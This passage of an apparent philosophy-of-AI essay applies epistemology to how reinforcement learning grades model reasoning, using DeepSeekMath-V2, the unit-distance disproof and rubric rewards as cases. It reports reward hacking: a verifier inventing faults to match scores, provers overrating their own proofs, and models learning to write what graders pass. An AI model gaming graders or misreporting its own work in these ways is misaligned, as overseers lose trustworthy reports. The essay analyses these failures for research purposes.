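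The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said he got the idea that the benzene molecule is a ring from a dream in which a snake bit its tail. Mizrahi's *AI4Science and the Context Distinction* uses it too. The dream is no evidence for the ring, but counting compounds can provide some. If benzene's six carbon atoms form a symmetrical ring, replacing one hydrogen atom should give only one compound and replacing two should give three, and chemists could check this. Kekulé told the story in 1890, 25 years after he published the theory. In the 1980s John Wotiz and Susanna Rudofsky argued that he had made it up, while the historian Alan Rocke has defended it, but the case for the ring doesn't depend on whether the story is true.

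### What survives the objections

Norwood Russell Hanson objected in the late 1950s that discovery has a logic as well as a psychology, because people can have better or worse reasons for taking an idea seriously. Once Kepler knew that Mars moves in an ellipse, he had a good reason to propose that Jupiter does too. He would need observations of Jupiter to have a good reason to accept it.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn found the distinction between discovery and justification very hard to apply to real episodes in science. He later argued that scientists share standards such as accuracy and simplicity but weigh them differently, partly because of their personal histories. If so, those histories affect which theories scientists accept as well as which ones they think of.

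Paul Hoyningen-Huene showed in 1987 that philosophers had used the same name for several distinctions. Some meant two stages in time, finding an idea and then testing it. Others contrasted a process with a method, empirical study with logical analysis, or the work of historians and psychologists with that of philosophers. The distinction in time is the easiest to refute, since scientists test ideas while still forming them, and models' reasoning traces also mix the two.

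The factual question of how someone arrived at a conclusion remains distinct from the normative question of whether the reasons support it. Hanson and Kuhn show that the answers are often entangled, but answering the first question does not answer the second.

The distinction between discovering a conclusion and justifying it doesn't match the dispute between reliabilists and internalists. A grader who strictly separates discovery from justification assesses only the finished argument. Reliabilists hold that a belief's causal history helps determine whether it is justified, but evidentialists care about part of that history too, since a well-founded belief has to be based on the evidence. Suppose that Turri's second juror, who decided by the defendant's looks, later writes out a flawless case from the evidence. The strict grader would give the written case full marks. Reliabilists and evidentialists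 would both still consider the juror's belief unjustified, unless he now holds it because of the case he wrote.

Nor must a reliabilist mark Kekulé down for dreaming. If he came to believe in the ring only after testing it, the process behind his belief included the tests, and that process can be reliable even though dreams aren't. Its reliability depends on both parts. Suppose 1% of a model's proposed proofs are correct, and a checker passes 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the faulty ones. These are the numbers from the clinic, so only 15.4% of the proofs that pass are correct. The result improves with either a stricter checker or a better source:

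| Proposed proofs that are correct | Faulty proofs the checker passes | Passed proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% |

Logic textbooks warn against the *genetic fallacy*, which is treating a claim's origin as settling whether the claim is true. But someone who relies on the checker's verdict needs to know about the source, just as A needed the base rate, while someone who has worked through the proof and seen that every step holds needs that information much less. Mizrahi allows for this by saying that scientists should assess an idea's origin as part of its justification if the origin bears on its truth.

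### Rewarding the written proof

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose by grading its finished arguments. Such proofs often have no final answer to check. Experts first scored a sample of proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. Shao and colleagues then trained a second model, the verifier, to list a proof's faults and predict its score without seeing a reference solution.

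At first the verifier's reward depended only on its output format and on how close its score came to the experts'. It could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults, so the grader could now produce flawed positives, as the prover had before. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. When they added its judgment to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also gave those quality ratings, so an independent judge might see a smaller improvement.

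The prover has to write a proof and then assess it. If the verifier gives the proof a score of $s$, the prover gives it $s'$, and the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment a quality mark of $m$, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m$$

With $m=1$ throughout, this comes to:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
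| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that can't find a proof therefore does best to report that it failed. Shao and colleagues added the self-assessment because the prover tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best, stopping when a proof passed every check or after 16 rounds. Human experts then marked the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. So grading the written argument can work well, at least on competition problems.

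Only the final response enters the reward formula, but reinforcement learning normally makes everything the model wrote on the way to a rewarded response more likely, including its search for a proof. A developer who grades only the proof is therefore in effect also grading the search by how useful it was in finding that proof.

She also has to decide what a finished argument may assume without proof. Under Shao and colleagues' instructions, a proof may cite a published result only if it also proves that result. Most research papers would fail this test, including the most discussed proof by an AI system.

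### The unit-distance proof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a unit square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, with about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that it must do so for any arrangement. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For some fixed $\delta>0$ and infinitely many $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs.

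Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof and their reactions to it. Erdős's grid amounts to using the numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, with more and more primes. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and uses a sequence of ever larger number systems, relying on earlier theorems to show that such a sequence exists. Their explicit version gives a $\delta$ of about $6\times10^{-38}$, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI reports that Will Sawin, a coauthor of the paper, has since raised $\delta$ to 0.014.

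People could check the proof without the model's trace. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to review it, writes that he soon convinced himself it was correct. *Remarks* improves on the proof, finding one part of the original argument needlessly subtle. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a translation of the whole argument into 14,831 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The translation assumes two earlier results, whose statements people compared with the published sources.

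The trace itself is not public. OpenAI released what it calls an "abridged version" of the chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, this is a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with Codex, another OpenAI model. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI nevertheless told the magazine, "We have released the chain of thought." Alon and colleagues say that the model generated the mathematics in the published proof in one go and that people then refined the exposition, also with Codex.

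This editing doesn't harm the proof, because a reader can check the edited version. Editing a trace matters more, because a trace is supposed to record what happened. Arul Shankar, another contributor to *Remarks*, observes that most of the model's thoughts went into looking for a counterexample, and that it moved quickly through many ideas before working methodically on the right one. A reader who has only a rewritten summary can't verify this, because the editors decided which failed attempts to keep and how much detail to include.

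The missing record also matters for credit. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the model's paper doesn't cite closely related earlier work. If a human author left it out, readers would assume that she didn't know it, but the model has in some sense seen all of it. Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought probably shows that the model drew on particular papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Readers can't tell from the finished argument where its ideas came from.

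Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, who complains that OpenAI disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing resources. He says people need this information to assess the result's scientific meaning. They do need it to judge what the model can do, but the proof alone settles whether Erdős's conjecture is false.

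### Opaque systems in science

Mizrahi uses the distinction to propose a rule that scientists may use opaque AI systems to come up with ideas but not to justify them. His main example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Scientists know the system's inputs and outputs but can't explain how it gets from one to the other. Mizrahi accepts that an idea can have an opaque source, as Kekulé's did when it came from a dream. But he argues that other scientists must be able to examine a justification, and that an opaque system's output alone gives them nothing to examine. He would relax the rule for systems whose workings people can explain.

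In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) think that language models seem to perform only the discovery half of Reichenbach's scheme, generating candidates without genuinely validating them, unless other systems are added.

The unit-distance result fits Mizrahi's rule well. An opaque model produced the proof, which people and a transparent proof checker confirmed. The result fits Floridi and colleagues' description less well, because the model's output was already a complete justification, regardless of the model's internal process.

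A reliabilist will reject the rule. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that scientists can be justified in trusting computer simulations they can't follow in detail, provided there is good evidence that the simulations are reliable, such as a record of success and tests against known results. The same argument would cover AlphaFold. If its predictions have matched laboratory measurements for thousands of proteins of a certain type, its prediction for another protein of that type is evidence about that protein's shape. Mizrahi is right that the prediction doesn't explain why the protein folds as it does, but scientists can have good evidence for a claim without being able to explain it, just as thermometer readings justified beliefs about temperature long before anyone understood heat.

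Mizrahi could answer that the published track record would then justify the conclusion, and that people can inspect it. This brings the two positions closer, but they would still disagree about a system whose good record nobody has checked, since a simple reliabilist requires the process to be reliable but doesn't require anyone to know that it is.

Under Mizrahi's rule, a developer could use fault reports from DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier as leads but could not accept a proof because it passed. If the verifier reports that step 6 divides by zero, a person can check that step, so the report is useful even though the verifier is opaque. If it reports no faults, it gives a person nothing specific to check, and the pass is only as reliable as the verifier's record. Sixty-four passes are better than one, but they are not independent, because the same model may miss the same flaw every time.

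### Marking the search or the argument

Not grading the search protects ideas that look bad at first. Sawin explains why experts would have had little reason to pursue the idea that worked. Generalizing Erdős's grid to any one fixed number system gave his bound again, with no sign that the choice of system mattered. Jacob Tsimerman, who had looked for a counterexample, considered letting the systems grow but found the prospect daunting. A grader with typical expert opinions might well have given low marks to the model's first steps toward that idea.

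The trouble comes from grading a suggestion as if it were an assertion. In the model's chain of thought, quoted by Alon and colleagues, the remark that the best arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous complexity leads to the suggestion, "Number fields deserve a closer look." This is one of Hanson's reasons for taking an idea seriously. It doesn't claim that the conjecture is false, so a grader shouldn't ask whether it supports that conclusion. An idea with a 2% chance of working shouldn't be asserted, but it may be well worth trying for an hour. A developer who does grade the search could ask whether each attempt was worth the effort, given the information available at the time.

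Failed attempts can also be useful. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that worked on the unit-distance problem after OpenAI's announcement, without internet access. Over 15 rounds, it carried objections and failed attempts forward to help choose what to try next. Its 22-page draft arrived at the same central idea. Penalizing every dead end would discourage a model from writing this kind of record.

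Marking the finished argument gives better protection against bad reasoning than marking the answer. The four-coin solution that earned full reward for a correct "two weighings" would fail, because its unsupported deductions are there on the page. But a prover trained this way learns to write whatever the verifier passes. Wood warns that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and that mathematicians aren't ready for this. The search can help here. If the model wrote "I can't prove this lemma" and then stated the lemma confidently in its proof, a grader who reads both will know where to look. (Whether the model would go on writing such admissions once they cost it marks is a separate problem.)

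A finished argument is least informative about how the model will do next time. Timothy Gowers writes that he was relieved to hear the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could imagine a computer trying many things until it got lucky. He doesn't claim this happened. But luck and insight can lead to the same proof, and a developer deciding whether to trust the model on the next problem would like to know which one led to it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want right answers for the right reasons so that they can trust these systems.

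Even a full trace of one success would not be enough because, as Wood notes, the result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI later measured how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computing. A reliabilist wants this kind of figure, but it covers only one problem, which OpenAI chose because a model had already solved it.

In mathematics a grader can at least ignore the search when deciding whether the conclusion is supported, because a valid proof is no weaker for coming after a hundred failures. This isn't true of conclusions that rest on data. Suppose a model tests 20 unrelated factors for a link with some disease, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a link where none exists. If there are no real links, the chance of finding at least one anyway is

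$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

If a model runs 20 tests and writes up only the one that "worked", its argument can look exactly like one from a model that ran a single test. The other 19 tests are part of the evidence, so an evidentialist would need to see them as much as a reliabilist would. For work of this kind, a grader who marks only the final argument should require it to list everything the model tried and check that list against the trace.

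## Cases in which the standards give opposite marks

In the clinic, reliabilists and internalists agree about A and B. They disagree about someone who reasons well from misleading evidence, and about someone who reliably reaches the truth but has no reason to give for it. Philosophers have standard examples of both, and similar cases occur in the work of language models.

### Norma and Vicki

Descartes imagined a demon that deceives someone about everything, and asked how anyone could know that they aren't its victim. Cohen (1984), in *Justification and truth*, asked instead whether the victim's beliefs are justified. Philosophers call this question the *new evil demon problem*.

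In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Graham compares two women, Norma and Vicki. Norma walks around a park and forms mostly true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki is her exact psychological duplicate, but floats in a vat while a computer feeds her the same experiences. When Norma sees a dog by the gate, Vicki seems to see one too. Nearly everything Vicki believes about her surroundings is false, and she has no way to find out.

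The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument against reliabilism in three lines, which for Vicki come to this:

1. Vicki's beliefs are no less justified than Norma's.
2. The processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it.

Conee and Feldman's view implies the first line, since Norma and Vicki are alike mentally. Cohen defends it by saying that justification is normative. He thinks someone whose belief fits the evidence she has isn't responsible for circumstances she couldn't know about.

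Some of Vicki's beliefs cause reliabilists little trouble. Suppose she believes that there are two dogs by the gate and one by the pond, and infers that there are at least three. Addition is just as reliable for a brain in a vat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Lyons points out that the victim's inferences are still conditionally reliable, which is good in itself even if her conclusions are unjustified. This is clearest for deduction, since whether dark clouds are a good sign of rain depends on what usually happens in the victim's world. The dispute is mainly about the beliefs she starts from, such as the belief that there is a dog by the gate.

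Lyons and several other reliabilists deny that these beliefs are justified. Graham calls this the "heroic" response. Its defenders usually grant that Vicki is rational, and say that internalists have confused being rational with being justified. Others call her beliefs blameless but unjustified. A nurse who gives a patient a mislabelled drug has done something she shouldn't have, but nobody would blame her if she had no way to know. Clayton Littlejohn and Timothy Williamson go further and hold that only knowledge is justified. By that standard A's false diagnosis is also unjustified, so a grader who adopted it would again fail every step with a false conclusion.

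Goldman's 1988 proposal distinguished two kinds of justification. A belief is *strongly* justified if the process behind it is reliable in the believer's own environment, and *weakly* justified if the process is unreliable there but the believer is blameless. Norma's beliefs are strongly justified and Vicki's weakly. BonJour replied that giving Vicki a lesser kind of justification doesn't explain the original judgment, which was that she is at least as justified as Norma. Goldman could drop the requirement of unreliability, so that both would be weakly justified, but blamelessness also seems too weak to describe what Vicki has. Someone whose captors have brainwashed him into a belief may also be blameless, and would then be weakly justified too, but Vicki is responding sensibly to what she seems to see. Robert Audi made a version of this point.

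### Reliable where?

Other reliabilists accept that Vicki is justified and look for a world where her way of forming beliefs is reliable. In 1986 Goldman proposed judging reliability in *normal worlds*, meaning worlds that fit people's general beliefs about the actual one. Perception is reliable in such worlds, so Vicki counts as justified. He gave up the idea two years later, partly because of an example he credited to Cohen. In the example, aliens live in a world that contains clairvoyance waves, which they detect as accurately as people detect light. Their beliefs seem justified, but clairvoyance isn't reliable in normal worlds. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz added that people's general beliefs might be crazy. If most people believed in witchcraft, for example, a normal world would contain witches.

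Later versions define reliability by the conditions that are normal for a particular process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jarrett Leplin counts a process as reliable if it would never produce false beliefs under normal conditions. Graham ties normal conditions to function, where a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. The normal conditions for perception don't include vats, so Vicki passes again. This also seems to work for the aliens, whose normal conditions would include clairvoyance waves. But it is hard to say which conditions are normal without just picking the ones in which the process works.

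Ernest Sosa and Juan Comesaña think "reliable" has two readings. In Sosa's terms, a belief is *apt*-justified if its source is reliable in the believer's world, and *adroit*-justified if its source is reliable in "our actual world". Vicki's beliefs are adroit-justified but not apt-justified. Philosophers call the view *indexical reliabilism* because what "our actual world" refers to, like "here", depends on who is speaking. Graham points out the odd result that the aliens speak truly when they say their clairvoyant beliefs are justified, but people on Earth speak falsely when they say the same about the same beliefs. Goldman objected that ordinary people don't judge beliefs relative to two sets of circumstances in this way.

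### A false line in a log

Suppose an AI agent is repairing a website. It reads in a log that last night's database update completed. It knows the update creates a table of customers, so it infers that the table exists. The inference is valid, but the update failed and there is no table.

If one log entry in a hundred is false, reading logs is a reliable process, and the agent was as unlucky as A was. Reliabilists and evidentialists can both pass its conclusion, so this case differs from Vicki's. The standards give opposite marks only if the false entries are systematic. Suppose a faulty script on this server writes "completed" after every update, though 70% of the updates fail. The agent has read thousands of accurate logs elsewhere and has seen no sign of trouble here.

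None of these philosophers wrote about logs, and no published experiment seems to have trained agents on false logs, so the marks below and the predictions after them are inferences.

| Standard | Mark for "the table exists" |
|---|---|
| Evidentialism | Pass, because it fits all the evidence the agent has |
| Simple reliabilism | Fail, because "completed" is right only 30% of the time on this server |
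| Reliability under normal conditions | Pass, if logging scripts normally record what happened |
| Indexical reliabilism | Pass by the standard of ordinary servers, fail by the standard of this one |
| Strong and weak justification | Weakly justified only |
| Lyons | Fail, with credit for the inference |
| Blameless but unjustified | Fail, with an excuse |

Lyons's mark is the most useful to a developer because it shows that the premise was wrong and the deduction was fine, as when A calculated correctly from a misread base rate. Indexical reliabilism suggests recording the environment in which a process was reliable. Excuses are hard to use in training. A person can accept that she was wrong but not to blame, whereas a low reward makes an agent less likely to repeat the step whether or not the grader thinks the agent was at fault.

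Unlike Vicki, the agent can often check, for example by listing the tables in the database with one command. Its conclusion therefore fails Goldman's condition about other reliable processes available to the believer. But the condition makes justification depend on luck again. An agent that skips the same check when the log is accurate still meets the condition, because the check would not have changed its conclusion.

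Conee and Feldman's standard concerns only the evidence a reasoner already has, so failing to look for more doesn't violate it. If a grader gives full marks to every conclusion that fits the agent's evidence, the agent has no reason to learn to check, because checking takes time and doesn't raise its marks.

If the grader penalises false conclusions instead, the result depends on how common false entries are and what mistakes cost. Let $f$ be the share of entries that are false, $L$ the cost of acting on a false one and $c$ the cost of a check that always reveals the truth. Checking pays when

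$$fL>c$$

With $L=50$ and $c=2$, the agent should check when more than 4% of entries are false. On ordinary servers, where 1% are false, skipping the check loses 0.5 points on average. On the faulty server, it loses 35. But suppose only one server in a hundred is faulty and the agent can't tell which. Then about 1.7% of the entries it reads are false, skipping the check loses about 0.85 points on average, and the agent learns not to check at all. It would learn to check before a more dangerous action, such as deleting the only backup. If that mistake loses 1,000 points, skipping the check loses about 17 on average.

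A developer who wants an agent to check its sources can therefore plant false entries in the training logs. If 10% of the entries are false, skipping the check loses 5 points, and checking becomes worthwhile. The agent may then waste time checking logs that are nearly always right, so the developer should also vary how trustworthy the logs are and give the agent a way to tell which ones to trust. If the agent cannot check, penalties can only make it trust logs less, including the accurate ones.

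It seems best to pass the inference and to grade, as a separate step, the decision to proceed without checking. The grader would judge that decision by what the agent could have known about the logs, not by whether this entry was false. The closest evidence comes from Sin and colleagues, who used a reward to train agents to wait for sufficient evidence before answering. Those agents lacked evidence rather than being misled by it, so it is unclear whether the same reward would train them to doubt a clear statement in a log.

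### Norman and Truetemp

BonJour's Norman has the opposite problem to Vicki's. His clairvoyance is completely reliable, but he has no reason to think so when it tells him that the President is in New York. In Keith Lehrer's 1990 example, a surgeon puts a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and causes him to believe the result. He doesn't know about the device, but he finds himself believing that it is, say, 18 degrees, and he is always right. Simple reliabilism counts both men as justified, while most people's first reaction is that neither is.

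BonJour also described a clairvoyant who has good evidence that clairvoyance doesn't exist. Goldman can deal with her case, because she would give up her belief if she relied on that evidence. Norman's case is harder because he has no evidence either way. In 1986 Goldman briefly suggested that Norman's belief starts out justified but loses its justification because something else in his situation defeats it. A reliabilist then has to say what defeats it. An obvious candidate is Norman's general knowledge that beliefs about distant events normally have an identifiable source, but BonJour could reply that Norman, as he described him, has no such reason for doubt.

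Approved-list reliabilism explains the reaction without fully endorsing it. On this theory, people judge beliefs using mental lists of good and bad processes. Norman's power is on neither list, but it resembles extrasensory perception, which is on the bad one, so people call his belief unjustified even though the story says that his power is reliable. They approve of Vicki's beliefs because perception is on the good list. On one version of the theory, whether it is true to call a belief "justified" depends on the speaker's list. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the lists determine only when people *call* a belief justified, while whether it is justified depends on actual reliability, so Norman would be justified after all. The same article applies weak justification to processes that a community believes to be reliable. By that definition, Norman is strongly but not weakly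 justified, the reverse of Vicki.

Lyons adds the condition that beliefs not based on inference must come from a *primal system*, such as eyesight. A primal system develops through a combination of learning and inborn constraints, and its results don't come from reasoning the believer could observe in herself. Lyons thinks that readers naturally imagine Norman's power as something recent, caused by radioactive waste or a surgeon's prank, and a surgeon did give Truetemp his device. As Graham describes it in *Against Inferential Reliabilism* (2014), Lyons's diagnosis is that reliabilists have been too lax about which beliefs count as basic. An advantage of his condition is that the clairvoyant aliens' beliefs meet it, if the aliens are born with their sense and learn to use it.

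A reliabilist can also insist that having no reasons doesn't matter. Philosophers often mention chicken-sexers, who can tell male chicks from female ones but can't say how. Many people would say that an expert chicken-sexer knows which chicks are male. Perhaps Norman seems different only because nobody has met anyone like him.

### Miracle steps

Language models produce something like Norman's belief while solving math problems. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a *miracle step* as a sudden jump to a correct expression or answer without a valid derivation. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes a wrong equation, solves it to get $x=-827$, and gives the correct answer, $x=73$, on the next line.

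Four annotators examined flawed positives from Qwen3-4B, a small model trained only on final answers. They read the model's solutions to competition and school problems and sorted the faults into six types. They found 21 miracle steps and 22 numerical coincidences, such as "cancelling" the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another type, with 34 cases, included dividing by a quantity without checking that it isn't zero.

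The model that wrote −827 and then 73 is worse off than Norman, because its own working contradicts its answer. It is more like the clairvoyant who has evidence against clairvoyance, and Goldman's theory counts both as unjustified. A jump may be more defensible when nothing contradicts it. In another example, a model has to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two failed guesses, it tries a third pair, which happens to be correct. Trying a pair is a good way to search, and as with Kekulé's dream, it doesn't matter where the idea came from. The fault is that the model then tests the pair only for $n=1$ and announces that it is the only solution.

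To discourage such solutions, Mang and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write a marking scheme, or *rubric*, for each training problem. Each rubric gives up to 10 points, requires explicit links between steps, and must be fair to any valid method. Gemini then marked many solutions with the rubrics, and the researchers trained a small model, the *rubric reward model*, to predict those marks. It reads the problem, the rubric and a whole solution, and gives a score from 0 to 10, which becomes the reward.

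This is approved-list reliabilism in practice, or nearly so. The six types of fault serve as a list of bad ways to reason, and a solution loses marks under the rubrics if it resembles them. But Goldman's lists come from experience of how often a way of forming beliefs succeeds. The annotators listed miracle steps because the steps lacked support, even though every one had led to a right answer, so an internalist would have compiled the same list.

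The rubric reward worked well on the measure that Mang and colleagues emphasise. For each problem from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition questions, they estimated the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts would have both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The chance averaged 26.7% for a model rewarded for answers alone and 62.6% for a model rewarded by rubric. When only the answer had to be right, the figures were about 58% and 84%. The measure is lenient, since one success in 1,024 attempts is enough, but the rubric-trained model also did better with fewer attempts and on three other sets of problems.

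Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, or by 71%. Two other faults also became less common, while some increased, most notably errors that don't affect the answer:

| Fault in a solution with the right answer | Trained on answers | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Condition not checked, such as dividing by a possible zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumption | 213 | 167 |
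| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The increase in harmless errors probably comes from longer solutions, which give the model more chances to make mistakes. The fall in miracle steps is harder to interpret, because the counts leave out any solution that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. Mang and colleagues reason that a rubric reward could never have corrected those solutions. But training on a rubric encourages the miracle steps that the rubric misses, so the count could fall even if the model still makes them.

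The solutions that people marked by hand give a rough check, although they were collected to test Gemini as a judge rather than to compare the two models. The annotators found faulty reasoning in 152 of the answer-trained model's 403 right answers (38%) and in 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%). This modest improvement fits the idea that training mostly replaced serious faults with minor ones. Gemini was also a harsh judge, since the annotators thought 93 of the 388 solutions it called faulty were sound. It was about equally harsh to both models, so this shouldn't favour either.

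### Recall or luck?

An evidentialist fails a miracle step because nothing in the solution supports the jump. A reliabilist's mark depends on where the jump came from. If the model remembered the answer from training, the jump might be quite reliable, but if the model guessed, it just got lucky.

Mang and colleagues tested this by making the model answer without any working and listing its 64 most likely answers. The list included the correct answer 33% to 73% of the time, depending on the set of problems. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different numbers picked at random would include the correct one 6.4% of the time. For problems where the model had taken a miracle step, the list included the correct answer 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed positive.

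So the jumps are probably not blind luck. The model has some access to the answer that doesn't depend on its written reasoning. Mang and colleagues think memory probably contributes. They argue that the problems are too hard to solve at a glance, since the model gets fewer than 20% right in one attempt even with written reasoning, and that the answers are too varied to guess. But they call the link with memory "correlational rather than causal". The annotators also found only 21 miracle steps, so the gap between 83% and 63% may rest on few problems. And having the answer among 64 candidates is much weaker than having it memorized. For one problem whose answer is 809, the candidates included 1012 and 1350, which no AIME problem can have as its answer. If the model had memorized the answer key, its candidates would be unlikely to include them. It looks more as if the model can roughly narrow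 down which numbers suit the problem.

A reliabilist needs a figure that the experiment doesn't provide. By definition, a miracle step arrives at something correct. When the model jumps to a wrong answer, the solution is simply wrong and nobody counts the jump. If the 175 miracle steps came from 200 unsupported jumps, jumping was right 87.5% of the time. If they came from 5,000, it was right 3.5% of the time. To find out, someone would have to mark unsupported jumps in wrong solutions as well as right ones. It would also help to change the numbers in each problem. A model that was remembering would tend to jump to the old answer, and a model with a good feel for the problem would jump to something near the new one. (Even then, the reliability of a jump would depend on whether the grader counts familiar problems, new ones or both.)

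Lyons's condition on primal systems doesn't settle the matter either. A model's memory develops through learning, within limits set by its design, and its results don't come from any reasoning the model writes down. In these respects it is more like eyesight than like Truetemp's device. But the condition is meant for beliefs that don't rest on inference, and a miracle step is usually presented as following from the lines above it. If the model wrote "I remember that the answer is 73 but can't derive it", a grader could treat the answer as recall, like the capital of France, and ask how good the model's memory is. When the model writes "therefore $x=73$", it presents the answer as derived, and the derivation is bad even if the model's memory is good.

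A developer who wants the model to do well on new problems has good reason to penalise a jump that comes from memory of old problems, even if it was reliable, because that memory won't help with new ones. The case for a penalty is weaker when the jump comes from an ability that carries over to new problems, as a chess master's feel for a position does.

### When the system is better than its graders

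Mang and colleagues also gave 32 difficult questions to four leading models of 2025. Annotators found faults in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and in 12 of o4-mini's 25. They noticed that o4-mini tended to write very short explanations, which made its reasoning hard to assess. Some of the faults they counted may therefore have been sound steps that it left out. As models improve, graders will more often meet correct judgments that they can't follow.

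Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and its grader 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 23% of questions:

$$0.95\times0.20+0.05\times0.80=0.23$$

The system and the grader disagree in 23% of cases, and the system is right in about 83% of those disagreements (19% of all cases). If the grader marks down every judgment she disagrees with, most of the judgments she penalises will therefore be correct. If the developer trains the system on those marks, the system will learn to give the answers she expects.

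Philosophers of science discuss a similar problem under the name *epistemic opacity*. By Paul Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque to someone if she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether its results are right. Durán and Formanek call their defence of trusting such systems *computational reliabilism*. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, list the four kinds of support that Durán and Formanek accept for calling a system reliable:

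- tests that the system was built correctly and matches the facts
- analysis of whether its results hold up when conditions change
- a history of successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts

A grader can use all four without understanding how the system reached any particular answer.

If Norman had checked fifty of his clairvoyant beliefs against the newspapers and found them all true, he would have a reason to trust the next one, and BonJour's complaint would be much weaker. Checking his clairvoyance against itself would give him no such reason. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne reads on her fuel gauge that the tank is full, concludes that the tank is full, and counts this as a success for the gauge. After enough readings she decides that the gauge is reliable, although nothing she did could have shown that it wasn't. A developer who uses a model to confirm its own unexplained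 judgments is in the same position.

Schmidt and Blatt think computational reliabilism gives too little attention to the people who use these systems. They discuss a robot for exploring dangerous buildings, which might report "door, 100%". A developer who knows the system's limits will treat this with some caution, while a new user may take it as certain. The same output can therefore lead one person to form beliefs reliably and another unreliably. They also argue that the required success rate depends on the stakes. The robot maps radiation, and an error could lead to deaths, so it has to be right far more often than a system whose mistakes do little harm.

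Few users can judge any of this, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. A certifier would need to know the system's main design choices and the problems its developers expect. For example, the robot's maps are designed for radiation from solid objects and could mislead a police officer in a contaminated laboratory. Its success with solid objects is little evidence that its maps would be accurate there. Schmidt and Blatt think that for some sensitive uses, no success rate may be enough without an explanation.

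They were writing about people who use opaque systems, not people who grade them, but their argument suggests how to treat an unexplained step from a system that outperforms its grader. The step gets no marks as an argument, because it gives the reader no reason to accept its conclusion. The conclusion can still be trusted as a judgment, to the extent that the system's independently tested record on similar questions supports it, and the grader's own disagreement should count for little against a much better record. She can still ask the system for reasons, but she shouldn't trust a well-tested judgment less merely because the explanation is poor, since chicken-sexers, for example, can judge accurately without being able to explain how.

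Building such a record requires checking judgments against the facts. An employer can test a chicken-sexer by waiting for the chicks to grow up, and a certifier can test the robot's maps with a radiation meter. But if a system judges that one plan for a city's flood defences will hold up better over fifty years than another, nobody can test that judgment for decades. The grader then has to decide how far the system's success on shorter forecasts supports this one, and if the system gives no reasons, she has little other evidence.

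## Measuring how reliable a kind of step is

A grader can't work out a step's success rate until she decides which other steps to count with it. This is the generality problem, which arises because every inference belongs to many kinds.

Suppose that 1% of people at A's clinic are ill, and 20% of people at a neighbouring clinic are. Each clinic gives the same test to 10,000 people. At A's clinic, as before, 585 people test positive, and the inference from "positive" to "not ill" is right for 495 of them, or 84.6%. At the second clinic, 1,800 ill people and 400 healthy people test positive, so the same inference is right for 18.2% of them. If the grader pools the two clinics, the inference is right for 895 of 2,785 people, or 32.1%.

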